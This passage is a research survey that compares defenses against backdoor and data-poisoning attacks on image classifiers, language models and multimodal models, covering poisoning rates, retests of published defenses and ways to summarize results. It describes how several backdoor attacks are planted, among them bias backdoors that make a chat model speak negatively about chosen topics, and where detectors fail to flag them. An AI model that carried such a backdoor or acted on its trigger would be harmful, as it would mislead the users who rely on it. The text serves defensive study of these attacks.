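Detectors that look for abnormal neurons can fail even against an attack that only alters data. Abad and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse and Unicorn, which try to reconstruct a trigger, and BAN, which adds adversarial noise to a model's neurons. The detectors recognized successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in several networks but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. Narcissus may need few unusual neurons because its trigger resembles features that the model already uses. This is a guess, since the test recorded only whether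 each detector flagged the model.

An attacker who can only supply data has little direct control over how the network stores the backdoor, so backdoors deliberately hidden in the weights mainly threaten people who download a trained model or outsource the training.

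## Language models and other systems: rate, number of samples and attack type

The ranking of defenses for language models changes with the attack or the model, as it does for image classifiers. There is much less evidence that it changes with the poisoning rate. The two defense comparisons below that vary the rate start at 5% and 10%, well above the rates at which fine-tuning failed on CIFAR-10. The rate may also be the wrong variable to study, because 1% can mean ten poisoned samples in one dataset and a million in another.

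### The same number of samples at different rates

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the language model. Larger models generally train on more text, so the poisoning rate an attacker needs would fall as models grow. The *SilentCall* experiments on a small language model suggest the same.

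The table shows what share of each of four training sets an attacker's 200 poisoned samples would make up, and how many poisoned samples a 1% rate would require.

| Training set | Samples | Share made up by 200 poisoned samples | Poisoned samples at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small fine-tuning set | 1,000 | 20% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.4% | 500 |
| ImageNet-1K | about 1.28 million | 0.016% | about 12,800 |
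| A hypothetical text corpus | 100 million | 0.0002% | 1 million |

If the number of poisoned samples determines whether an attack works, testing a defense at 1% on the text corpus would be a poor guide to how it performs against this attacker, who has 200 documents rather than a million. A test at 20% on the small fine-tuning set would be closer to this attacker's situation, even though 20% sounds like an extreme rate.

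A constant number also changes what a filter must achieve. If a backdoor needs at least $m$ poisoned samples and the attacker plants $n$, the filter has to find more than a share

$$1-\frac{m}{n}$$

of them. With $n=200$ and $m=100$, that is just over half, however large the dataset. The cost in clean data does grow, though. A filter that wrongly flags 5% of clean samples would discard about 5 million documents from the text corpus.

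The order of the filters could also change, because a larger dataset should weaken spectral signatures much more than SCAn. Spectral signatures needs a wider gap between poisoned and clean features when the poisoned share of a class is smaller. If the class becomes 100 times larger and the number of poisoned samples stays the same, the required gap becomes ten times larger. SCAn's evidence depends mainly on the number of poisoned samples, so it should hardly change. This is only a prediction from the formulas, and it assumes that the actual gap between poisoned and clean features doesn't depend on the size of the dataset.

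If extra clean examples strengthen the poisoned ones, as Clarke and colleagues found, dataset size matters even when the number of poisoned examples is constant.

### Two attacks whose success curves cross

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, held the poisoning rate at 1% and varied the size of an image dataset, so the number of poisoned images changed in proportion. The success curves of two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, crossed, so which attack looked stronger at 1% depended on the dataset's size.

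Neither of these is a backdoor attack. The attacker adds no trigger and wants the model to misclassify one particular image, the target. In feature collision, the attacker slightly alters some training images until the network's features for each of them nearly match those of the target. In convex polytope, the attacker alters a group of images so that the target's features are a weighted average of theirs:

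$$f(x_t) \approx \sum_j c_j\, f(x_j), \qquad c_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_j c_j = 1 .$$

Here $f$ gives the network's features, $x_t$ is the target and the $x_j$ are the poisoned images. The network learns to assign the poisoned images their label, and it tends to assign the target the same one.

Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that the percentage poisoned is not a useful measure for comparing attacks. But their experiment doesn't show that the number of poisoned images is the right measure either. If only that number mattered, and more poison helped, success should have risen steadily as the dataset grew, but it showed no consistent trend. For these attacks, at least, researchers would need to report both the number of poisoned images and the size of the dataset.

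The same poisoning rate can mean very different numbers of poisoned images. The original tests of the convex polytope attack and the label-consistent (LC) backdoor attack both used a rate of 1%, which was 5 images in a fine-tuning set of 500 for the first and 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 for the second. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated these tests, the attacks succeeded in 88% and 86% of trials, respectively.

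In their standardized benchmark, LC's success rate on CIFAR-10 then fell to 1.00%, even though the attacker still poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images. But the attacker could now change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255 instead of 16, and the victims were ordinary networks instead of an unusually narrow one. Such differences may also be why LC at a 1% poisoning rate is so strong in Min and colleagues' experiments and so weak elsewhere.

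The ranking of feature collision and convex polytope also reverses between the benchmark's two datasets. In these tests, the victim retrains only the last layer of a network that the attacker knows. On CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images out of 2,500, convex polytope succeeded in 33% of trials and feature collision in 22%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 250 out of about 50,000, feature collision succeeded in 49% and convex polytope in 14%. The CIFAR-10 difference is less than twice its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The networks also differed, so the datasets alone may not explain the reversal.

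The benchmark includes no defenses, but it still matters for ranking them. A defense that does well against the strongest attack on a small dataset at a 1% poisoning rate may face a different strongest attack on a large dataset at the same rate.

### Bias backdoors at rates from 5% to 100%

Most work on backdoors assumes an outsider who can alter only a small part of the training data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that builds a model and wants it to express a slanted opinion. The company can poison as much of the training data as it likes, so the experiments use poisoning rates of 5%, 33%, 50% and 100%.

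The main model is Llama-2-7B-chat, an open chat model from 2023. The backdoors are meant to make it answer negatively or positively about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI. Das and colleagues use another language model, GPT-5-nano, to rate how negative each answer is, and convert the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Llama scores 0.13 without a backdoor. The positive backdoors hardly worked because its answers were already positive, so only the negative ones test the defenses.

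There are five attacks:

- Virtual prompt injection (VPI) uses the topic itself as the trigger. GPT-4 writes the poisoned answers as though the question had included an instruction to be negative.
- The composite backdoor attack (CBA) spreads several trigger words over different parts of the prompt, and all of them must be present.
- EmbedX first optimizes a trigger in the model's internal representation of words, then ties ordinary words to it.
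- SFT is plain fine-tuning on negative answers about the topic.
- DPO trains the model to prefer a negative answer to its own original one.

CROW fine-tunes the model so that its internal state changes more smoothly between layers, on the assumption that a trigger makes the state change erratically. CleanGen leaves the model unchanged and runs a second, clean model beside it. When the suspect model gives a word a much higher probability than the clean model does, CleanGen replaces that word with the clean model's prediction.

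The table gives the negativity averaged over the three topics. A good defense should bring it back to about 0.13.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | No defense | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPI | 5% | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| VPI | 33% | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| VPI | 50% | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| VPI | 100% | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.14 |
| CBA | 5% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| CBA | 100% | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
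| EmbedX | 5% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| EmbedX | 100% | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| SFT | 5% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| SFT | 100% | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 5% | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| DPO | 100% | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.13 |

CleanGen works at every rate. CROW gets steadily worse against VPI as the rate rises, but it was already the weaker defense at 5%, so the ranking doesn't change. Against CBA at 100%, CROW is ahead by 0.01, which is too little to count as a reversal.

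Against VPI, CROW is better than no defense at a 5% poisoning rate, where it reduces the bias somewhat, but worse from 33% upwards, where the model is more negative after CROW than before. The same reversal occurred with a second version of VPI, in which each poisoned answer contains a normal response followed by the negative one. There, CROW lowered the score from 0.53 to 0.35 at 5% and raised it from 0.48 to 0.54 at 100%.

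Das and colleagues suggest that a higher poisoning rate embeds the backdoor more strongly, citing the fact that it also made the attacks more effective. This explanation doesn't fit VPI very well, since VPI's score without a defense was about the same at 5% and 100%. The model must have changed with the rate in some way that this score doesn't measure.

At poisoning rates of 5%, 33% and 50%, SFT's score without a defense stayed between 0.13 and 0.15, so there was no backdoor to remove. The attack worked only when all the training data were poisoned, both on this model and on its larger 13B version.

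CleanGen also had a considerable advantage because its second model was the original Llama-2-7B-chat, from before the attack. A defender who has the clean original could use that instead, unless the new version has learned something they need. CROW does not use a clean model, but it damages the model it defends. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which the original scores 46%, models scored about 40% after CROW for VPI without the added normal response and for CBA, but only about 30% for SFT and DPO. CleanGen kept scores close to 46% but required holding two models in memory. The poisoning rate had little effect on CROW's damage to the model or CleanGen's memory use.

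### Language-model defenses that trade places when the attack changes

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Plato's Form*, compare seven defenses against several attacks, and here the order does change. One of the seven is their own method, ProtoPurify. It starts by planting many known backdoors in a base model. For each, it subtracts the weights of a model that had the same training without the poison:

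$$v = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}} .$$

ProtoPurify averages these differences to get a prototype of how backdoors change weights. It then splits the suspect model's change from the base model into components and shrinks those that align most closely with the prototype.

The next table shows results for Llama3-8B, a model from 2024, on SST-2, a dataset of movie-review sentences to be classified as positive or negative. BadNet uses a fixed trigger in the text. BadEdit plants its backdoor by editing the weights directly, so it has no meaningful poisoning rate. LETHE is a defense that merges the suspect model with a small clean one and adds harmless relevant text to the prompt. Each cell gives the ASR, then the clean accuracy, in percent.

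| Attack | No defense | Fine-tuning | CROW | LETHE | ProtoPurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBA | 100 / 95.7 | 9.9 / 58.1 | 29.2 / 62.1 | 57.8 / 93.5 | 4.4 / 91.3 |
| BadEdit | 93.2 / 95.1 | 11.8 / 73.3 | 15.7 / 69.2 | 19.1 / 79.8 | 9.3 / 92.5 |
| VPI | 100 / 96.4 | 24.0 / 76.5 | 11.2 / 85.6 | 17.6 / 92.6 | 16.3 / 93.8 |
| BadNet | 100 / 95.4 | 24.7 / 77.4 | 49.0 / 94.0 | 19.1 / 93.5 | 9.3 / 92.5 |

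CROW ranks first of these four defenses by ASR against VPI and last against BadNet. LETHE ranks last against CBA and second against BadNet. These changes in rank are much larger than any the poisoning rate caused in the study of bias backdoors.

Some of these reversals disappear when accuracy is taken into account. Fine-tuning's low ASR against CBA is nearly worthless because the model is right only 58.1% of the time, which is not much better than chance with two classes. Part of CROW's lead over LETHE in that row also comes from a large loss of accuracy. DER, which penalizes such losses, puts LETHE marginally ahead of CROW against CBA (0.70 to 0.69) and well ahead against BadNet (0.90 to 0.75), so by DER their ranking does not reverse between these two attacks.

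The ranking also reverses on Mistral-7B, another model in the comparison. CROW does better than LETHE against CBA (0.62 to 0.48), but LETHE does better against BadNet (0.92 to 0.75).

However, attack type doesn't reliably predict which defense works better. Chen and colleagues tested CROW and LETHE on five classification datasets. With Llama3-8B, CROW leaves a lower ASR than LETHE against CBA on SST-2 and Emotion, but a higher one against BadNet. Both results are reversed on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. LETHE leaves a lower ASR against both attacks on the other two datasets. A defender who knew the attack was CBA would still need to test CROW and LETHE on similar data to choose between them.

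ProtoPurify is usually the best defense or close to it, but its developers ran all the competing defenses themselves. Using it also requires knowing which base model the suspect model came from, because it works on the difference between the two.

Results for CROW against VPI also conflict. Das and colleagues found that CROW left most of VPI's bias in place or increased it. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama3-8B, CROW reduced VPI's ASR from 100% to 0% on two classification datasets and from 99% to 15% on a conversational one. The models differ, and so does the attacker's goal, which can be to change a class label or the tone of an opinion. A defense's result against one use of an attack may not carry over to another use of the same attack.

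### Multimodal models: the goal of the attack and the choice of model

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* varies the attacker's goal but uses the same trigger, a black square on an image, throughout its main tests. Depending on the attack, the square makes the model refuse to answer, insert a fixed string into its answer, or describe a dog as a boat. DiSP, the paper's proposed defense, hides the parts of the image that influence the output most, has the backdoored model answer again, and then fine-tunes the model on the new answers.

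The paper compares DiSP with two main competitors. The first prunes the 30% of weights closest to zero, following *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defenses for language models. The second is an idealized filter that removes every poisoned sample without a mistake. The figures are ASRs on two models.

| Attacker's goal | Model | No defense | Pruning | Perfect filter | DiSP |
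|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | LLaDA-V | 98.5% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 1.0% |
| Inserted text | LLaDA-V | 92.5% | 15.0% | 74.5% | 0.5% |
| Dog as boat | LLaDA-V | 94.5% | 39.0% | 78.5% | 0.5% |
| Refusal | LaViDa | 93.5% | 90.0% | 59.5% | 1.5% |
| Inserted text | LaViDa | 93.5% | 83.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Dog as boat | LaViDa | 90.0% | 92.0% | 26.0% | 1.0% |

Within each model, the attacker's goal changes how well pruning and filtering work but not which works better. Pruning works better for all three goals on LLaDA-V, and filtering does on LaViDa. The trigger is a square in the corner of the image for LLaDA-V and in the center for LaViDa, so its position, rather than the model, could explain the different rankings.

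Even after a perfect filter, 74.5% of attacks still succeed, although a model trained only on clean data had an ASR of 0%. The retraining after filtering must therefore have started from the backdoored model and been too weak to erase the backdoor. The filter's results reflect this weak retraining more than the filtering itself. A defender who still had the original model could retrain it on the filtered data and should get an ASR close to 0%.

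The poisoning rate mattered less in the test that varied it from 10% to 50%. DiSP may have held up partly because it keeps the triggered images and gives them harmless answers. At a higher rate, it has more examples that teach the model to ignore the trigger.

The fine-tuning set in this test had only 1,000 examples, so poisoning rates of 10% to 50% correspond to 100 to 500 poisoned samples. On CIFAR-10, the same counts would be rates of 0.2% to 1%, which cover the range in which image defenses changed rank most often. DiSP kept its lead throughout the test, but the test reaches that range only if what matters is the number of poisoned samples rather than the rate. Repeating it with 100 poisoned samples in a set of 10,000 would help show which of the two matters.

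## Surveys and independent retests of published winners

Researchers who propose a defense usually choose the conditions in which they compare it with other defenses. Abad and colleagues found that a typical paper uses three datasets, one to three types of network and one to five attacks, and compares the new defense with five or six older ones.

This leaves a lot of room for luck. Suppose a new defense and five rivals are equally good, so the new one comes first in one comparison out of six. If its inventors try four sets of conditions and publish the most favorable, it comes first with probability

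$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^4 \approx 52\% .$$

This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers who keep adjusting a method until it works on CIFAR-10 are making much the same selection.

### What defense papers test

About 10% of papers test a poisoning rate of 20%, twice as many as test 0.5%. Papers favor rates of 1% and 5%, and this choice can affect which defense ranks first. In Min and colleagues' ResNet-18 tests against LC, ANP ranked ahead of i-BAU, FT+SAM and NGF at 1% and 5% but behind all three at 0.5%.

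BadNets and Blended are the most common attacks, and none of the five most common is newer than 2021. Abad and colleagues name SIG as the newest of the five and date it to 2021, but they cite a different paper from the one that introduced it, *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption* (Barni, Kallas and Tondi, 2019).

The survey contradicts itself on how often papers test against adaptive attackers, who know the defense and design their attack around it. Its introduction says papers "almost never" do, but by its own count, which is the better guide, about 58% do (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences).

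Many papers also leave out clean accuracy. At security conferences, about 80% of papers report ASR and 39% report clean accuracy, so at least 41% report ASR without clean accuracy. At AI conferences, the figures are 65% and 48%, so at least 17% do the same. If defenses were ranked by ASR alone, AIBD would be the best on CIFAR-100 at a 0.5% poisoning rate, even though its models are about 3% accurate.

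Results also depend on the network. On CIFAR-100, Trap and Replace left an average ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121 and about 51% on the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Most papers test networks from the ResNet family, so they would miss this difference.

### Retests of FST, AWM and RNP

Dunnett and colleagues retested several defenses that had outperformed rivals in the papers that introduced them. One was FST, which resets the last layer and pushes its weights away from their old values. In the pooled results, FST had a slightly lower median attack success rate than plain fine-tuning and lost slightly less clean accuracy, but it did worse on recovery accuracy. Dunnett and colleagues therefore list it among the methods that do not surpass plain fine-tuning.

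FST lost on recovery accuracy, which the original FST paper had not reported. According to Dunnett and colleagues, SAU is the only method in their survey whose original paper measured it.

The retest's poisoning rates probably also put FST at a disadvantage. FST can improve most on plain fine-tuning at low rates, where plain fine-tuning tends to fail, but a third of the retest's scenarios have a rate of 10% and none has a rate below 1%.

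Adversarial weight masking (AWM, which the retest also abbreviates to AWN) and reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) were both designed to improve on ANP, but ANP consistently did better than either. AWM and RNP preserved clean accuracy well but left a high median ASR and poor recovery.

AWM learns a mask $m$ over the network's weights $\theta$, much as ANP does, but it disturbs the input images instead of the weights. It minimizes

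$$\lambda_1 L(m\odot\theta) + \lambda_2 \max_{\|\delta\|_1\le\epsilon} L_\delta(m\odot\theta) + \lambda_3\|m\|_1 ,$$

where $L$ is the error on the tuning set and $L_\delta$ is the error after adding the same disturbance $\delta$ to every image. The last term pushes mask values towards zero. It is a plain sum, so a network with three times as many mask values can incur three times the penalty. Dunnett and colleagues point out that this makes it hard to find one set of weights $\lambda$ for different networks. They used $\lambda_3 = 10^{-7}$ on all three datasets.

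RNP first trains the model to make errors on the clean tuning set, on the theory that this destroys the ordinary features and spares the backdoor. It then learns a mask that makes the damaged model accurate again. The filters that the mask switches off should belong to the backdoor, so RNP removes them from the original model. The theory requires the damaged model to tend to predict the attacker's target class. RNP's inventors supported this with a set of feature maps but did not check it across a wide range of settings.

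### The 2018 baselines

Fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning both date from 2018. Fine-pruning is still the third most common baseline in the survey.

Dunnett and colleagues compared fine-pruning with eight other pruning methods on median attack success rate (ASR), loss of clean accuracy and recovery. None beat fine-pruning on all three, though ANP, BNP, CLP and NPD came close. AWM, RNP and MM-BD, which caps the activity inside the network, left a high ASR. Neural Cleanse was clearly worse than fine-pruning on ASR and recovery.

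This test is hard to pass, though. A newer method exactly as good as fine-pruning would win on all three medians only one time in eight if chance decided each median independently. Eight such methods would all fail about a third of the time. The result gives little support to claims of large improvements, but it doesn't show that the newer methods are worse. Fine-pruning also has an advantage over most of the others because it ends by fine-tuning the pruned model.

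Two methods, SAU and FT-SAM, beat plain fine-tuning on ASR and recovery, but both lost more clean accuracy, so they would also fail the three-score test. By that standard, none of the 14 other methods beats the 2018 baseline.

Medians can also make a defense look safer than it is. Fine-pruning, BNP and CLP all have low median ASRs, but each has a long tail of runs in which the backdoor survived. A defender gets only one run and can't tell whether the backdoor survived it.

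### Fewer clean images

The table shows how many clean images the retest's three tuning-set sizes came to on each dataset.

| Dataset | 2 per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| GTSRB | 86 | 430 | 4,300 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 400 | 2,000 | 20,000 |

Two-thirds of the retest's CIFAR-10 results come from tuning sets much smaller than the 1,000 images Min and colleagues used or the 2,500 Zhu and colleagues used. A method that works with 1,000 images but fails with 20 would get a mediocre median in the retest, even if its inventors had reported their results correctly.

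FST worked with 50 images in its original paper's tests, but it trains a new last layer in only 10 passes through the tuning set. With batches of 128 images, that is 80 updates for a set of 1,000 images and 10 for a set of 20. If the retest also used 10 passes, 10 updates may have been too few to train the new layer.

The size of the tuning set affects the comparison of AWM and ANP differently. AWM's inventors designed it for defenders with little data, after finding that ANP became ineffective on CIFAR-10 with fewer than 100 clean images. Only two of the nine cells in the table use fewer than 100 clean images, so the pooled comparison mostly covers conditions in which there is no particular reason to expect AWM to do better.

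In the retest, ANP's median ASR rose as the tuning set shrank, which partly supports the AWM paper. BNP's clean accuracy and recovery hardly changed, while NPD lost more clean accuracy. SAU degraded less than the other fine-tuning methods.

### Default settings and unfamiliar networks

Dunnett and colleagues ran AWM, RNP, FST, MM-BD and PBE with the inventors' code and published settings. Using default settings may also have made some defenses perform worse than they could have, and Abad and colleagues give the same caution about their own benchmark.

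Min and colleagues, by contrast, adjusted the settings of FT+SAM and ANP for their tests. A real defender couldn't choose settings by ASR, and even choosing by clean accuracy requires holding back some of the scarce clean images to measure it. Tests with default settings may therefore understate what a defense can do but still fairly indicate what a defender would get. For comparisons between papers, Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for every defense or tuning each one equally.

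The same setting can also have different effects on different datasets. The retest used an "unlearn threshold" of 0.1 for RNP on all three datasets. If this is the accuracy at which RNP stops damaging the model, it equals random guessing on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, 10% accuracy is 20 times better than random guessing, so RNP would have stopped with many of the ordinary features intact.

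The retest set FST's penalty coefficient to 0.2 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 on GTSRB and 0.001 on Tiny ImageNet, but did not adjust it for the network. The penalty grows with the squared length of the last layer's weights, which depends on the network, and Dunnett and colleagues note that FST does not account for this.

Even the settings of a winner can be unclear. The retest's list gives SAU the values $\lambda_1=1$, $\lambda_2=0$ and then $\lambda_1=1$ again. In Dunnett and colleagues' formula for SAU, $\lambda_2$ is the weight on making the original and repaired models agree on a wrong answer, so a value of zero would switch off SAU's main idea. The repeated $\lambda_1$ suggests that the list may use $\lambda_2$ for a different weight, but anyone trying to reproduce SAU's success would need to check.

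Results also varied across the four networks in the retest. CLP lost much more clean accuracy on EfficientNet-B3 than on the others, and ANP and NPD left a noticeably higher ASR on MobileNetV3-Large. SAU was the most consistent across networks. The i-BAU code didn't run on MobileNetV3-Large, so i-BAU's median covers only three networks and its rank is less certain.

The retest changed all these conditions at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to a defense's fall. For FST, one could find out by reproducing Min and colleagues' result in their setup, then changing the tuning set, the network and the dataset one at a time.

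### How much results vary between identical runs

Some winners may have ranked first because of a lucky run. Abad and colleagues ran ten trials with BadNets at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half of the defenses, while clean accuracy was stable for most, so checking only clean accuracy would not reveal the problem.

The paper shows the spread in a plot but doesn't state standard deviations. Applying a single figure to every attack would be risky anyway, because the test covered one attack on one network, at the poisoning rate where the choice of poisoned images probably matters most.

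The size of the swings depends on how a defense fails. If an average ASR of 10% comes from one complete failure in ten runs, the standard deviation is

$$100\sqrt{0.9\times 0.1} = 30 \text{ points}.$$

The 2,798 successful runs in the benchmark took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. Running every experiment ten times would take more than four and a half years on the same hardware. The alternative is to test fewer conditions. The original computing time would cover ten runs each of about 280 combinations of defense and condition.

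### How large a gap makes a reversal real

In a reversal, defense A beats defense B in one condition and loses to it in another. Both gaps must be larger than chance would produce, so the smaller gap decides. If ASR has a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, and each defense has $n$ runs in each condition, a reasonable threshold for both gaps is

$$1.645\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} \approx \frac{2.3\,s}{\sqrt{n}} .$$

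The factor 1.645 limits the risk of a false reversal to 5%. The risk is greatest when one defense is far ahead in one condition and the two are truly equal in the other, because a false reversal then requires only a chance gap in the second condition, in favor of the defense that trails in the first.

With one run per defense, the smaller gap must exceed $2.3s$, and researchers have to estimate $s$ from another experiment. If they estimate $s$ from their own runs, the threshold is about $1.7s$ with three runs per defense, $1.2s$ with five and $0.8s$ with ten.

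The next table shows how much noise some of the reversals in published results could withstand. The NAD and PDB figures are averages over four attacks and four networks, so the last row assumes 16 runs per defense. The other rows assume one run per defense.

| Defenses | Conditions | Smaller gap in ASR | Holds if $s$ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANP and NGF | LC at 1% and 0.5% | 46.2 points | 20 points |
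| CROW and LETHE | CBA and BadNet on SST-2 | 28.6 points | 12 points |
| FT+SAM and NGF | SIG at 5% and 0.5% | 23.6 points | 10 points |
| FT+SAM and NGF | SIG at 5% and 1% | 14.0 points | 6 points |
| NAD and PDB | CIFAR-100 averages at 5% and 20% | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |

The reversal between ANP and NGF is the least likely of these to be noise, while the one between NAD and PDB could easily be noise. If the standard deviation were 30 points, noise could explain all of them. When a reversal comes from single runs and each gap is below about 25 points, it seems sensible to treat it as tentative until someone reproduces it.

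The formula assumes that ASRs follow a bell curve around their average, which is wrong for a defense that either works or fails completely. A simpler check without this assumption uses three runs per defense. Every run of A should have a lower ASR than every run of B in the first condition, and a higher one in the second. Within each condition, two equally good defenses would separate this way, in a given direction, one time in 20.

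Researchers can get more from a few runs by testing both defenses on the same poisoned models with the same tuning images, then analyzing the difference within each pair. A backdoor that is unusually hard to remove should raise both attack success rates, so much of its effect may cancel out in the difference. Researchers should still plant the backdoor again for each repeat.

These thresholds apply to a reversal that someone chose to test in advance. Four defenses, four attacks and three poisoning rates allow 72 tests for a reversal (six pairs of defenses, four attacks and three pairs of rates). If each test has a 5% risk of a false reversal, chance could produce three or four in the worst case. Keeping the total risk at 5% would raise the threshold for single runs from $2.3s$ to about $4.5s$. The reversal between ANP and NGF would then exceed the threshold only if $s$ were below about 10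 points.

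## Ways to summarize a defense across conditions

Choosing one defense requires summarizing results from many conditions in a few numbers, and the choice of summary can change which defense ranks first. Min and colleagues tested 19 combinations of attack and poisoning rate with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Among four established defenses in these tests, ANP has the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) but also the highest ASR in any single condition.

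### Mean, median and worst case

The figures below are ASRs after defense, recomputed from the 19 individual results.

| Defense | Mean | Median | Mean of the four worst | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 7.90% | 1.44% | 30.88% | 98.17% |
| NGF | 15.00% | 10.03% | 41.27% | 59.08% |
| i-BAU | 21.35% | 10.33% | 63.17% | 84.97% |
| FT+SAM | 22.09% | 17.27% | 57.90% | 84.37% |

ANP drops from first to last because of one condition, LC at a 0.5% poisoning rate. Without that condition, its highest ASR would be 12.12%, its mean would be 2.89%, and it would rank first in every column.

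Which column to use depends on the attacker. An attacker who knows the defense and can choose both the attack and the poisoning rate will pick the condition where the defense is weakest, so the worst case is the relevant figure. An average is more informative if the attacker uses a standard attack, although a plain mean treats all 19 conditions as equally likely.

The worst case has practical drawbacks, though. It can only rise as researchers test more conditions, so a thoroughly tested defense may look worse than one tested under only a few. Here it also comes from a single run. Averaging the worst fifth of the conditions is a reasonable compromise, and ANP again ranks first by that measure. Even when only the two worst results are averaged, ANP and NGF are level at about 55%.

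On GTSRB, where the same paper covers 16 conditions, i-BAU has the lowest mean (10.6%, against 15.7% for ANP), but ANP has the lowest median (0.2%) and the lowest worst case (57.6%). So the CIFAR-10 pattern, in which ANP is good on average and bad in the worst case, does not hold on GTSRB.

The choice of summary does not matter when one defense leads in almost every condition. FST has a mean of 0.52% and a worst case of 3.07% on the same 19 CIFAR-10 conditions, so it ranks first by every summary in the table. But these results come from FST's inventors, and FST did not keep this lead in the independent retest.

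Published averages can also be wrong. Min and colleagues report a mean ASR of 54.46% for i-BAU with a standard deviation of 143.15, which is impossible for values between 0 and 100. Replacing i-BAU's listed ASR of 6.76% against SSBA at a 5% poisoning rate with 636 reproduces both figures exactly, so someone may have typed 6.36 without the decimal point.

Because of this mistake, Min and colleagues write that FST's average ASR on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB is 32.16 points lower than i-BAU's, but the individual results give about 15.5 points. They also report a mean clean accuracy of 90.07% for FT+SAM, which is lower than any of the 19 values it averages. The correct mean is 92.07%, which moves FT+SAM from last to first among the four defenses on clean accuracy.

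### Measures of spread

The standard deviation is the most common measure of how much a defense's results vary. Across the 19 conditions, it is 17.0 points for NGF, 22.1 for ANP, 23.7 for FT+SAM and 25.9 for i-BAU. Again, one condition accounts for most of ANP's figure: without LC at 0.5%, it would be 3.1 points. A low standard deviation doesn't show that a defense works, because a defense that left an ASR of 90% in every condition would have a standard deviation of zero.

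Dunnett and colleagues use box plots, which show the median, the middle half of the results and the tails. This is more informative than a mean with a standard deviation because it shows whether a defense usually works but sometimes fails completely. They draw separate plots for ASR, loss of clean accuracy and recovery. This makes each score easy to read, but a reader can't tell whether the same runs did badly on more than one.

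In an extreme case, a defense could leave the backdoor in place in 49% of runs and ruin clean accuracy in a different 49%. Median ASR and median clean accuracy would both look excellent, even though only 2% of runs succeeded. Dunnett and colleagues saw a milder version of this with FT-SAM. On networks where fewer runs lost a lot of accuracy, more runs often kept a high ASR, and vice versa.

Abad and colleagues propose the mean absolute difference score (MADS) to measure how consistent a defense is across datasets. They take each experimental setting $e$, calculate the average ASR over the datasets, $\mu_e$, and then average the distances from it:

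$$\text{MADS} = \frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\left|\text{ASR}_{e,i}-\mu_e\right| .$$

$E$ is the number of settings and $|D|$ is the number of datasets. A defense with ASRs of 0%, 0% and 30% on three datasets scores 13.3, while one with 90% on all three scores 0, the best possible score.

In the benchmark by Abad and colleagues, only Trap and Replace, i-BAU and PDB come near zero. On ImageNet-1K, however, Trap and Replace leaves the model with 12% to 15% accuracy, i-BAU with 1% to 2%, and PDB fails altogether. Abad and colleagues point out this problem.

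The score measures spread across datasets, but the same formula works for poisoning rates. Applied to the average CIFAR-100 results at 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, the formula gives 0.7 points for i-BAU, 3.3 for Trap and Replace, 4.9 for NAD, 7.1 for PDB and 11.5 for BadExpert. Spread is useful only alongside a measure of quality, because a defense can be consistently poor. i-BAU varies the least by far, but its clean accuracy is below 41% at every rate, roughly half that of an undefended model.

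### Counting the conditions in which a defense works

Another approach is to set a limit on ASR and count the conditions in which a defense stays within it. Repeating this for every limit gives a curve, a simple form of performance profile. The table gives five points on the curve for the 19 CIFAR-10 conditions.

| Defense | ASR up to 5% | Up to 10% | Up to 20% | Up to 50% | Up to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
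| ANP | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| NGF | 8 | 9 | 13 | 17 | 19 |
| i-BAU | 7 | 8 | 13 | 17 | 17 |
| FT+SAM | 8 | 8 | 11 | 17 | 17 |

A curve showing how many conditions have an ASR below each limit makes the choice between ANP and NGF much clearer than a mean does. ANP almost always removes the backdoor but fails completely once, while NGF often leaves part of the backdoor but never leaves an ASR above 60%. The curve is also safer than a count at a single limit, because a small change in the limit can change the count. NGF has three results between 10% and 11%, so raising the limit from 10% to 11% would raise its count from 9 to 12.

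Performance profiles come from comparisons of optimization software, where researchers divide each program's result by the best result on the same problem. This works badly for ASR because the best result can be zero. FST leaves an ASR of 0.00% against BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate, so every other defense's ratio would be infinite. An ASR of 0.8% would also count as twice as bad as 0.4%, although the difference hardly matters to a defender. Fixed limits avoid both problems, and a defense's curve stays the same when someone adds another defense to the comparison.

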